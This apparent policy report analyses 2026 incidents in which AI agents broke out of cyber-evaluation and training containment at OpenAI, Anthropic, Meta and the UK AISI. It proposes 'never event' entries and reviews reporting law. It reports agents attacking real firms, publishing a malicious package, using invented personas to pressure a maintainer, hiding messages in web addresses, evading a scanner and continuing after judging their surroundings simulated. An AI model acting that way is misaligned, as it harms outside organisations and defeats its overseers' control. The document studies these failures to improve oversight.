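At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a security tool picked up unusual requests inside OpenAI's network, where agents were attacking the company's infrastructure. The alert was unrelated to Hugging Face, but it led OpenAI to its own agents. Between then and 17:37, when staff began stopping the runs, agents read 956 entries from a store of passwords and keys. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a different research model, in a separate run that day, found key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to create a new administrator credential. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face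 credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials after its breach.

An OpenAI staff member told TIME anonymously that the company carefully monitors agents on its internal coding platform, but runs evaluations on a separate system that it does not monitor by default. OpenAI's report largely supports this. Before the incident, the company's monitoring of models' written reasoning had focused on internal coding work. But security tools monitored the network around the evaluations and produced alerts on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July. OpenAI lacked a way to see what the agents were trying to do, and it did not fully act on the alerts. It estimates that its current monitoring of reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

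Outside investigators have checked only part of this account. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, sent three people to work at OpenAI for six days without payment. Redwood Research says the three looked mostly at 7 to 13 July, and that OpenAI's own investigation process was outside their scope. The account of 27 June therefore comes from OpenAI alone.

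### One test environment, three developers

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to review its own tests. Anthropic began on 23 July and stopped all its cyber evaluations that day. By the next day it had found three incidents among 141,006 runs in which Claude could have got online. All three involved Irregular's misconfigured test environments. On 27 July Anthropic told Irregular and began contacting the three organisations its models had broken into. It reached two of them, and neither had noticed the break-in.

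The intended barrier, a machine with no route to the internet, was never in place, which left only the false statement in the prompt. Nobody monitored the runs live, although each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. A person checking the logs every few hours would have had a good chance of interrupting the runs.

The Opus 4.7 attack was the most serious of the three in Anthropic's July account. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public library used by Python programmers. Fifteen real systems installed it in about an hour, before the library's security checks removed it. One of the 15 belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used credentials from that system to get into the company's database. In the third, a research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped after identifying the company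 as real.

The first review missed an incident because the AI agent Anthropic used to find the relevant transcripts overlooked a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff discovered these runs in August while preparing material for METR, which is conducting an independent investigation. In one run, from January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

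Anthropic then widened its search to 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found no other incident as serious, which is reassuring but not conclusive, because an earlier AI-led search had missed one of the four incidents. The later account also adds that in the Opus 4.7 incident the model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records, which makes the incident look worse.

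Other developers used the same environment. On 29 July, two days after hearing from Anthropic, Irregular told OpenAI that OpenAI's model had attacked a real website. The model had also used credentials it found to operate the site. Meta's model Muse Spark 1.1 had broken into a company. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* quotes a source who said the model changed that company's internal systems. Meta confirmed the break-in on 5 August and blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, according to a Reuters report in The News.

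Meta has published much less than Anthropic or OpenAI. eSecurity Planet's *Meta AI Agent Exploited Third-Party Flaw During Cybersecurity Test* notes that Meta has not named the affected company, identified the systems or said whether the model exposed any data. Irregular told Meta about the incident, so Meta does not appear to have found it through its own monitoring. Two days after Meta's statement, US Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta questioning its containment, its ability to detect anomalies in real time, and how it decides to reduce safeguards during tests.

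Anthropic began its search only because OpenAI had published its own incident, and the search exposed a fault that affected three developers. OpenAI might not have traced its incident so quickly if Hugging Face had kept quiet about its breach.

### How far were the models at fault?

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents to be closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, meaning the setup was more at fault than the models' behaviour. The models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. Anthropic has since revised its judgment and says it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude wrote.

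Mythos 5 caused the most concern. Anthropic re-ran the model from points partway through its attack while changing the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but did not meaningfully change what it did. It backed down only when the evidence was unambiguous. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model individual pieces of computer output from the attack, without the surrounding context, the copies were much more likely to recognise that the systems were real. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had interpreted the evidence in a way that justified carrying on.

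The other two models behaved differently. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was allowed to attack, and almost never questioned that assumption. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. The research model had stopped by itself, which made it seem the best behaved, but it continued attacking in most re-runs, so it may have stopped only by luck.

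Anthropic also built a simulated exercise with a similar fault. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 per cent of attempts, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. These figures may not apply to real incidents, because the newer models acted harmfully only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which was true this time.

This evidence puts some of the fault on the models, and therefore on how Anthropic trained them. A model's judgement matters far more when the main barrier is only an instruction. But the evidence does not excuse the missing barrier, and Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

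### The UK institute's open connection

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had deliberately given its agents internet access and turned off the developers' hacking filters. A virtual machine kept the agents away from AISI's own systems, and AISI's *Incident Report* stresses that no agent escaped it. But little besides the task prompt kept them from attacking anyone else on the internet. The prompt listed the networks they could attack and some systems they could not, but gave no rules for the open internet.

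AISI tested seven models in 122 runs, and agents went beyond the task in 10 of them. GPT-5.6 Sol took two of the 19 unsanctioned actions, both in a single run. Mythos 5 took the other 17, in nine of its 43 runs, or about a fifth. This is not a general rate of misbehaviour, because most of the actions came from one sustained effort by one agent, and an error in some prompts led agents to think they could not solve the task without going beyond its scope. However, some agents went out of bounds even with the correct instructions.

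In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project, using several invented people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and a member of the public who suspected the code was malicious opened it only inside a secure environment. AISI acknowledges that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

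Separate runs also affected each other, as they had at OpenAI. The runs used separate machines, but agents could find what others had left on the open internet. One agent posted public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents reused accounts and materials it had left behind. GPT-5.6 Sol used an access token that another developer's agent had left in public view.

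The activity began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring detected data leaving a test machine through a network that hides the origin of traffic. The evaluation team started reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and AISI had ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. Later that day, it cut off all users' access to the models and briefed the National Cyber Security Centre, according to the legal news service Out-Law. AISI did not contact OpenAI about OpenAI's model until 3 August.

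This was by far the fastest response of the summer, but it started with an alert about unusual traffic. AISI had no monitoring designed for the evaluation itself, and such monitoring could have caught the agents earlier. It could also have used the fine-grained network controls it already had in all its other evaluations, which were a stronger barrier. AISI had once judged open access to be an acceptable risk, and admits that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. The test started four days after OpenAI's public disclosure.

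### A training run that would not stop

OpenAI had another incident on 20 September, this time during training. An agent practising how to search for information was supposed to use a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the network filtering and reached a public chatbot service. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's report on the incident. The company's safety case, its written argument that the run was safe, had assumed both that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any successful attempt.

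This time, monitoring flagged the agent within 15 minutes, and a human reviewer began looking at the case three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and staff stopped the run by hand about two and a half hours later. A later review found that monitoring had missed other attempts to use the same gap.

These timings come from Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). Forkast is an AI-written news site, and its article confuses the Hugging Face attack with another OpenAI incident, so its account of the background is unreliable. However, it quotes OpenAI's report on the manual shutdown, and TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) also reports that the automatic shutdown failed.

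OpenAI paused training, evaluation and all tool use for its most capable models. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) notes that the company had already upgraded its security after the July attack. The upgrades may well have made detection faster, but they did not close every route or guarantee that staff could stop a run once they had detected it. Reaching a chatbot caused no reported harm. Forkast reports that Transluce, an AI research organisation, found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. Nobody has established whether the two events are connected.

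### The German wiki and the Australian health portal

Two other OpenAI incidents became public in September, months after they happened or began. In the first, agents took over a nearly abandoned German wiki for software developers. Outside researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts on the site, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The researchers reconstructed the deleted pages from the edit history, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

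OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it. Nolan (2026) writes in Fortune that the events closely resembled those leading up to the Hugging Face attack, and that unnamed employees told Reuters they had known about the agents on the wiki for weeks. If they had, OpenAI failed less at detecting the incident than at disclosing it. Because the company did not tell the public, other developers lost a chance to learn from the incident.

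The second incident involved Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that in June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching the cost of public healthcare reached non-public files on the scheme's statistics portal. OpenAI notified the government 84 days after the agent gained access, and Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, complained to OpenAI's chief executive about the delay. The agent may also have compromised three other government systems, according to *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026).

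"Medicare breach" makes the incident sound worse than the evidence so far suggests. The portal publishes statistics that anyone can download, and OpenAI and the Australian government both say there is no evidence that the agent reached patients' records. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) compares their accounts. OpenAI says the agent saw aggregate health statistics and the names of internal files. Albanese says it also wrote files to an internal server, but investigators had not confirmed this as of late September. Even by OpenAI's account, the agent reached parts of the system that the government had not meant outsiders to access.

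### Agents at work inside companies

Some incidents happened while agents did ordinary work. At Meta, an in-house agent posted technical advice on an internal forum without approval. An employee followed the advice and mistakenly widened access permissions, which exposed company and user-related data to engineers who should not have seen it. The exposure lasted about two hours, according to Particle.news' *Meta Confirms ‘Sev 1’ Incident*, a summary of press reports. Meta rated the incident "Sev 1", a high severity level, and said nobody had mishandled user data. A source said there was no sign anyone had looked at the data, but this may have been luck.

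The agent posted without a person's approval, which was the missing barrier. Approval would not have been a strong barrier, because a reviewer could have missed the bad advice just as the employee did. A human, rather than the agent, took the last step of opening the data, so a rule that covered only the agent's own actions would miss this incident.

OpenAI staff were using a new model on long research tasks and told it to report one set of results only on Slack, the company's internal messaging service. The public instructions for the benchmark it was working on were to submit results on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The model followed the public instructions and spent about an hour finding a way past the restrictions on outside access, according to IT Brief. Earlier models had given up when they met the same restrictions. In another task, the model worked around a security scanner and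 told the user it was doing so. OpenAI paused internal use of the model because of incidents like these.

According to Booth, Anthropic learned of one incident when its model Mythos emailed a researcher who was eating lunch in a park. Mythos was running inside the company and should not have had the access to do this. Anthropic disclosed the incident in April.

### How the incidents compare

Operators were better at noticing trouble on their own networks than harm to other organisations. The alerts at OpenAI on 19 July and at AISI on 28 July came from general security tools that monitored each organisation's systems. The agents' activity at Hugging Face triggered no alert at OpenAI, and Anthropic received no alert while its models were inside three other organisations' systems.

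Agents also kept running after they were detected. AISI took an hour to stop its agent after an alert. In September, OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop an agent, although it had detected it much sooner. On 19 July, OpenAI took five and a half hours just to begin stopping its runs. On 27 June, it had an alert and chose not to stop the agent.

In the table, time to detection is the time from the first known unauthorised action to when the operator recognised a problem, unless the entry gives another measure.

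| Incident | Barrier meant to hold | Monitoring | Time to detection | Who detected it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face, July | Sandbox linked only to an internal package server, which had flaws | Network security alerts; no routine monitoring of agents' reasoning | 8 days after the break-in began; signs since May | Hugging Face found the attack; OpenAI traced it to its agents |
| Anthropic, three incidents, earliest in April | No internet connection; never in place | None live | About three months for the earliest | Anthropic, in a review of old runs |
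| Anthropic, fourth incident, January | No internet connection; never in place | None live | About seven months | Anthropic, while preparing files for METR |
| OpenAI's model at Irregular | No internet connection; never in place | Unclear | Unclear | Irregular told OpenAI |
| Meta's model at Irregular | No internet connection; never in place | Unclear | Unclear | Irregular told Meta |
| AISI, July | Prompt setting out the permitted targets; internet open on purpose | General security monitoring | About three days | AISI's security team |
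| OpenAI training run, September | Stored copy of the web, with a gap in the network filter | Live, with an automatic shutdown that failed | 15 minutes | OpenAI's monitoring system |
| OpenAI and the German wiki | Unclear | Unclear | Staff reportedly knew for weeks before the public did | Outside researchers made it public |
| OpenAI and Australia's Medicare, June | The portal's limits on non-public files | Unclear | 84 days until OpenAI told Australia | Unclear |
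| Meta's in-house agent | Approval before posting | Unclear | Exposure lasted about two hours | Unclear |
| OpenAI's long-running model | Sandbox, and an instruction to post only on Slack | A security scanner, which the model evaded in one task | Unclear | Unclear |

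## Which containment failures could meet the medical test?

The failures that best fit the medical idea of a never event are undramatic ones, such as an operator starting a dangerous test without checking that it is sealed, or letting a run continue after an alert. The most alarming events of 2026 fit less well, because no developer had a reliable barrier against unknown software flaws, and nobody can say for certain whether an agent knew it was attacking a real company.

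### Four questions

The medical criteria suggest four questions to ask about any proposed entry:

- Could outsiders with access to the records agree that the event happened?
- Is it serious, or plainly able to become so?
- Does a strong barrier against it exist today?
- Is that barrier in the developer's hands?

The English and American lists both required events to be clear and serious. The question about barriers uses England's current definition, which counts only the top three levels of the hierarchy of controls: elimination, substitution and engineering. The question about control adapts the American requirement that a facility's policies significantly influence the risk.

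England's standard for barriers is the better one to borrow, even though England is abandoning it. The American test depends on whether staff departed from accepted practice, which in AI testing has done little to protect outsiders. AISI might have had nothing to report under the American test since, by its own account, open internet access with the misuse filters off had been common in evaluations of the most advanced models.

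No health authority or AI regulator has endorsed this four-question adaptation of the medical test, and the verdicts in the table are judgements that others could dispute. The table covers only three of the questions because all eight candidates are serious enough to meet the other one. Each could lead to a break-in or a permanent loss of data.

| Candidate | Clear to outsiders? | Best barrier and its level | Who controls it | Verdict |
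|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards-off evaluation starts with an unintended internet route that nobody checked for | Yes | No route (elimination); automatic test before the start (engineering) | Developer and its contractors | Qualifies |
| Such a run has internet access and no live monitoring | Yes, once "live monitoring" has a definition | Launch system that refuses unmonitored runs (engineering) | Developer and its contractors | Qualifies if reworded |
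| Run continues after an alert that an agent crossed its boundary | Yes, with a time limit | Automatic pause (engineering) | Whoever runs the agent | Qualifies, narrowly |
| Stop control fails when triggered | Yes | Independent second stop (engineering) | Whoever runs the agent | Needs no entry of its own |
| Live agent can destroy production data and backups without separate approval | Yes | Account that cannot delete backups (elimination) | Usually the customer | Qualifies, but mostly for a different list |
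| Agent escapes through an unknown software flaw | Yes | Physical isolation (elimination), often impractical | Partly the developer | Probably fails |
| Agent knowingly attacks a real target | No | Training and instructions (administrative) | Developer | Probably fails |
| Internet access granted on purpose without stated limits | No | Network that allows only listed addresses (engineering) | Whoever runs the test | Qualifies if reworded |

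England's 2012 rule that an event must have happened before would not exclude any of these, since each has at least one reported case.

### Similar proposals

No AI developer appears to have published a list of "never events". The closest proposal is the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), a draft from the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 120 organisations including Nvidia and Cisco. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), members would report any AI system that enters someone else's system without authorisation or breaches confidential information. They would also report any agent that keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects it has no permission, which is similar to the candidate about ignored alerts. The first confidential report would be due within four business days.

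The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* describes SAFE's aim as learning from incidents and near misses. SAFE would not presume that the operator could have prevented them, so it is a reporting scheme that could run alongside a never-events list.

Others have proposed parts of the idea. METR, an AI evaluation organisation, wants companies to log cases in which agents violate their developers' intentions and to investigate the most serious in depth, The Decoder reported. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) gives a short list of events that should trigger an international response before anyone has confirmed any harm: AI help with weapons of mass destruction, the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), and a developer's loss of control. *Pre-Deployment Autonomy Red Lines* (2026), a post on the personal blog tianpan.co,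 proposes "autonomy red lines", things that an agent may never do without human approval.

### Open routes and missing monitors

An unintended internet route is the clearest candidate, because a developer can remove it. Heidy Khlaaf, who once audited high-risk systems such as those in nuclear power plants, told Booth that such plants often "air gap" their systems, or physically cut them off from the internet. Jason Keirstead of the company LangGuard AI told The Stack, a technology news site, that high-security tests normally put the test environment behind a hardware data diode, which lets data travel in only one direction. Both measures eliminate the route, since no software setting can restore the missing connection.

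A developer that can't go that far can still use good engineering controls. A firewall can block all outside traffic by default, and the launch system can test for internet access from inside the environment and block the run if it finds any. A checklist that asked an engineer to do the same test would be an administrative control and too weak to count.

The test also has to run on the machines the model can access. In the incidents involving Irregular, Anthropic says the open connection was on the machines Claude accessed during the evaluation. A test run from Anthropic's own computers could have passed even though those machines were online. Irregular controlled the environment, but Anthropic could have refused to start until it had a test result from every machine in it.

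Passing the test would not prove that an environment was secure. According to the timeline in OpenAI's technical report, three attempts to reach outside addresses through its rebuilt package server failed on 6 July, but agents got through by another method on 8 July. The report also warns that gaps can appear when several unrelated changes combine over days or weeks. A long run therefore needs repeated tests, though even these will mostly find access routes that were left open rather than previously unknown flaws.

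Missing monitoring is a good candidate, but its condition is badly worded. OpenAI and Anthropic both believed their runs were offline, so they would have thought a rule about runs "with internet access" didn't apply to them. The entry should cover every hacking evaluation run with safeguards off, including those the operator believes are sealed. A launch system could then block any run until a monitor was connected.

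The technology to monitor models' written reasoning already exists. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that before July the company used it in many of its main training runs, but not in the evaluations in which the agents escaped.

"Live monitoring" needs a definition, because AISI's security team was watching network traffic during its tests and could argue that this counted. A reasonable minimum would be a system that reads the agent's own actions during the run and can alert someone at any hour. Such a monitor will sometimes miss things, as OpenAI's did in September. Nobody can wholly prevent misses, so they should not count as never events, but a developer can always prevent a run from starting without a monitor.

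### Runs that do not stop

An outsider could establish from the alert and the run's logs that OpenAI let its agents continue on 27 June. But alerts are sometimes false, and staff need time to check them, so an entry on the list needs to set a deadline.

A rule telling staff to stop the run is an administrative control. An engineering control would be a timer that pauses the run at the deadline unless someone has shown that the alert was false. In August, OpenAI was still working on software to end an evaluation when nobody responded to an alert. By September it had an automatic shutdown on at least one training run, but that shutdown failed. Because the barrier exists but is immature, this failure meets the test less clearly than the open route does.

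Researchers may object that false alarms would keep interrupting valuable work. How much a false alarm disrupts their work depends on whether they can resume the run afterwards. In a talk on 1 July, the OpenAI engineer Abhishek Bhardwaj described long-running agents whose state the company can save and later restore, according to The Stack. For those agents, a false alarm should delay the work without destroying it.

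The failure of a stop control is a less suitable entry because any device can fail. The preventable mistake is relying on a single control. A second, independent control, such as cutting the network connection to the whole environment, would be an engineering barrier. Bruce (2026), in *The AI ‘kill switch’ is becoming a design requirement at health systems*, reports that health systems now design the stop control for an AI tool before they launch it.

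A control that fails to stop a run doesn't need a separate entry. If a backup stops the run before the deadline, the failure is a near miss. If nothing stops it by then, the run has continued after an alert, which the entry on alerts already covers.

### Agents that can delete everything

Deployed agents can do serious damage without leaving the systems they are supposed to use. A post on the personal blog tianpan.co describes an agent that disregarded the safety rules in its prompt and caused a 30-hour outage and the permanent loss of months of customer records. The post is weak evidence for the details, but it is true that written rules do not physically stop an agent.

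The operator can give the agent an account that can't delete backups, which is elimination, or have the system block deletion until a second person approves, which is engineering. Both are better barriers than telling the agent to ask first, which is only an administrative control. An auditor could check the account's permissions before anything goes wrong.

But the customer usually sets those permissions, and the AI developer may not know what backups the customer has. This entry would therefore suit a list for companies that use agents. It would apply to an AI lab only when the lab ran agents on its own systems. It is also debatable whether destroying the data counts as a containment failure, since the operator gave the agent access to it.

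### Escape through an unknown flaw

OpenAI wrote that the Hugging Face incident "should never have occurred". An outsider could confirm from the logs that the agents escaped, and the escape was plainly serious. But the incident probably still fails the test, because OpenAI had tested the sandbox and the agents got out by combining unreported flaws that OpenAI didn't know it needed to repair.

Bhardwaj had made a similar point in his talk. OpenAI's sandboxes were small virtual machines, each with its own operating-system kernel, which he said made escape much harder but not impossible. The weak point in July was the package server outside the virtual machines. An OpenAI employee told Booth that it is "impossible to patch every single thing that a creative AI can do".

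Khlaaf's and Keirstead's comments suggest a good reply, which is that physical isolation makes unknown flaws much less important. If a package server has no internet connection, a bug in it cannot give agents a route to the internet. Keirstead argued that the agents did not need access to such a server, because they could have asked people, or other agents outside, to put the packages in a read-only location.

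This is persuasive about the package server, but it would be hard to turn into a general rule. A model has to send commands to its sandbox and read the results, so a one-way device could not sit between them and would have to enclose both. An outside tester that uses a model on the developer's servers also cannot cut every connection.

A list could still cover the decision to connect the sandbox to a server that was online. OpenAI now says it uses technical controls to keep high-risk runs from reaching the internet directly or indirectly, and that it provides cached web content for work that needs it. If that proves practical, a future list could treat any indirect route to the internet as a never event. It could also include a second escape through a flaw the supplier had already fixed, because the flaw would by then be known.

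Barriers that are strong today may also fail against more capable agents. Ajeya Cotra of METR, who helped to investigate the incident, told Axios that focusing only on securing test environments is a "losing battle", because agents will be much more capable in six months. A sandbox that holds one model may not hold its successor, unlike a spinal connector, which stays incompatible with intravenous syringes. Whoever keeps the list would have to review it far more often than hospitals review theirs, perhaps with each new generation of models.

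### Attacks on targets the agent knows are real

The word "knowingly" is the problem with this candidate. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four runs that the company it was attacking was real, but in two it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 wrote that publishing its malicious package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", then decided it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year 2026.

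OpenAI's agents were no easier to interpret. One described the attack on Hugging Face as "arguably unauthorized" but stayed focused on its goal. A second paused because the task did not cover real systems, then treated a "GO" message from another agent as permission. Reviewers could reasonably disagree about what any of these agents knew. Anthropic has withdrawn some of its claims about what Claude believed, and AISI says it cannot be certain when its agents understood that their actions were real.

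The barriers are also weak. The main ones are training the model to stop and telling it what it may attack. OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT could make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during the same hacking evaluation, but this protection still depends on the model behaving as intended. In the hierarchy of controls, it is closest to instructing and training staff.

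Removing "knowingly" would make the event much easier to verify. The SAFE draft does this: "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable." That rule is sensible for reporting, but it does not show that an event was preventable. For example, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into real companies. OpenAI's agents had to exploit unknown flaws to get online, while Anthropic's used a connection that a simple test would have found.

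Leaving these attacks off the list would look strange to the public. England's proposed shorter list had the same drawback because it would have dropped wrong-site surgery. The best answer is to report every attack on an outsider through a scheme such as SAFE and reserve the never-events list for the missing barriers that allowed some of those attacks.

### Internet access granted on purpose

AISI deliberately connected its agents to the internet, so nobody could have found the problem by testing for an open route. The proposed entry, "internet access without stated limits", is too vague to apply even to this case. AISI's prompt stated some limits, but none on how the agents could use the open internet, so auditors could disagree about whether AISI had stated its limits.

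Clearer instructions would solve only part of the problem, because a prompt is a weak barrier. The entry should require the network to enforce a written list of permitted addresses. If the operator has no list, or the list permits the whole internet, the event has occurred. AISI already enforced network limits in its other evaluations, so the barrier was available and under its control.

The operator should also have to record who approved the access and why. AISI now requires active justification for internet access, an administrative control that is useful mainly as a supplement to the network limits. OpenAI says it will review how it agrees on scope, monitoring, stop conditions and credential handling in outside tests. An approval record could cover the same points.

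The main objection is that limits would make the test less realistic than AISI wanted. Letting agents read any website but not post to one would be a compromise, but agents could still send information out through the addresses of the pages they request. OpenAI found that agents in training hid messages to each other inside web addresses. In AISI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol also registered accounts with outside services and made a server on its test machine reachable from the public internet. A short list of permitted addresses would have blocked much of this, but AISI would have learned less about what a determined attacker could do with the same model.

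### One incident, several failures

Each of the three main cases includes some failures that belong on a never-events list and some that don't. The next table uses the reworded entries on monitoring and deliberate access.

| Case | Failure | Qualifies? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Agents escaped through unknown flaws | No | No reliable barrier |
| | No live monitoring of the agents' actions | Yes | OpenAI used such monitors elsewhere |
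| | The run continued after the alert of 27 June | Yes | Staff could have paused it |
| Anthropic and Irregular | Test machines had an open internet route | Yes | A simple test would have found it |
| | No live monitoring | Yes | The launch system could have required it |
| | Opus 4.7 carried on after recognising a real company | No | Depends on what the model believed |
| AISI | Internet access had no limits that the network enforced | Yes | AISI used such limits in other tests |
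| | No monitoring built for the evaluation | Yes | General security tools were not enough |
| | Agents tried to deceive real people | No | Only training and instructions stood in the way |

Judging each failure separately is fairer than classifying whole incidents, which would give the wrong result for OpenAI. If the Hugging Face attack did not count because the flaws were unknown, the decision of 27 June would not count either. If the whole attack did count, investigators would have to presume that OpenAI could have prevented agents from finding flaws that the software's own supplier had missed.

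The classification also relies on hindsight. England's rules list only events that existing national guidance tells hospitals how to prevent, and no equivalent guidance bound these three organisations in July 2026. AISI had published sandboxing guidelines, which advise tailoring the sandbox to the design of the evaluation, but they were not binding. A list should therefore apply only to incidents that happen after it is published.

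### Should the list name the condition or the harm?

The listed event should be the unsafe condition, such as an open internet route, whether or not harm follows, because the operator controls the condition, while harm also depends on what the agent tries and how well its target defends itself. In AISI's most serious case, a volunteer's caution prevented the damage but did not make AISI's setup any safer.

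The operator can also see the condition more easily than the harm. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact in July had not noticed the break-ins. Gomez and colleagues argue for acting before harm is confirmed when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and nobody can see both the risk and the resulting harm. They cite the World Health Organization's rule that countries must report even a single case of smallpox.

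An open route clearly meets the visibility condition, but it is unlikely to cause severe harm in any one run. Anthropic's July review found break-ins in six of 141,006 runs. The comparison with smallpox therefore overstates the danger. A stronger reason to list open routes is that operators can find and prevent them.

However, The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, which summarises a December 2025 meeting of 36 experts, warns that broad definitions of an incident can produce too many reports to be useful. For example, one configuration mistake could affect thousands of runs and generate thousands of reports. The paper recommends compulsory reports for severe incidents and voluntary ones for near misses.

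Counting causes instead of runs would largely solve this. Gomez and colleagues note that European financial rules already group computer incidents with the same root cause. An AI developer could report one misconfiguration as one event, along with the number of runs affected and any harm done. A brief gap in containment that no agent detected would still count as a never event, much as wrong-site surgery counts when the surgeon stops after one small cut.

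### Two draft entries

These drafts cover four of the candidates. The first combines accidental and deliberate internet access, and the second combines ignored alerts with failed stop controls. The first also covers some unmonitored runs, but only because they have an open route.

| | Open internet route | Run not stopped |
|---|---|---|
| **Event** | During a safeguards-off evaluation, a machine in the test environment can reach an internet address that is not on the run's written list of permitted addresses. | An agent can still act 60 minutes after an alert that it has crossed its boundary. |
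| **Scope** | Every such evaluation of a developer's model, including those that contractors host | Every evaluation or training run in which an agent has tools |
| **Definitions** | "Can reach" means that an ordinary request gets a reply, directly or through another service. With no list, no address is permitted. A list may not permit the whole internet. | An "alert" is an automated warning, or a report from anyone inside or outside the organisation, of activity beyond the agent's written permissions. The clock starts when the organisation receives it. |
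| **Exclusion** | An agent opened the route through a previously unreported software flaw, and the software's supplier confirms the flaw. | Within the 60 minutes, a named responder records evidence that the alert was false. |
| **Harm required** | None | None |
| **Evidence** | Permitted list, network settings, test results from every machine, traffic logs | Time of the alert, responder's notes, time of the agent's last action |
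| **Counting** | One event per misconfiguration or decision to grant access, with the number of runs affected | One event per incident, even if it produces several alerts |

The entry on open routes would cover both the Irregular misconfiguration and AISI's deliberate access, but the report should state whether the access was accidental or deliberate, because the remedies differ. The entry would exclude OpenAI's July escape, which involved unknown flaws in the package server's software. OpenAI reported the flaws to JFrog, which makes the software, and worked with JFrog to reproduce them and check the fixes. The supplier's confirmation matters because a company could otherwise describe its own configuration mistake as an unknown flaw.

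The 60-minute limit is based on OpenAI's response targets and AISI's actual response time. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and for the most severe alerts it gives them another 30 minutes to either show that the alert is false or pause the run. AISI ended all its runs within roughly an hour of its alert, so a reviewer would need to check its logs to tell whether it met the limit. OpenAI would have missed the limit on 27 June, on 19 July and in September.

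An operator with no monitoring would receive few alerts and could easily avoid the second entry. Missing live monitoring therefore needs its own entry, so that operators don't benefit from going without it. Sixty minutes is a compromise with the tools available now, and harm can come sooner, as it did with Mythos 5's malicious package.

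## What must AI developers already report?

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, no American law clearly required OpenAI to tell a regulator. California had a law on reporting AI safety incidents, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect in January 2027, but all three apply mainly after somebody has been hurt. The European Union's rules cover more kinds of harm, though they may not apply to a model that a company never releases. SAFE, the draft industry reporting scheme, would cover the attack, but joining it is voluntary.

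### What counts as an incident in California

California's law applies to developers of "frontier models", meaning models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four kinds of "critical safety incident" that they must report:

- somebody tampers with, steals or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this results in death or bodily injury;
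- a "catastrophic risk" comes true and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

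Press accounts often reduce these rules to the two figures. Booth, for example, wrote that companies must disclose an incident only if it risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. But the law also requires them to disclose an incident if loss of control or tampering with the weights causes even a single injury. In those cases, a risk of injury is not enough.

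Requiring bodily injury suits cars and medical devices better than AI agents, which work on computers and usually harm data, credentials and software. Under California's definitions, a developer would not have to report the theft of a model's weights if nobody was injured and the damage stayed below the catastrophic level. Legislators chose this limit when they amended the bill to restrict certain categories of incident to those that actually result in harm, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

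### Did the agents deceive OpenAI?

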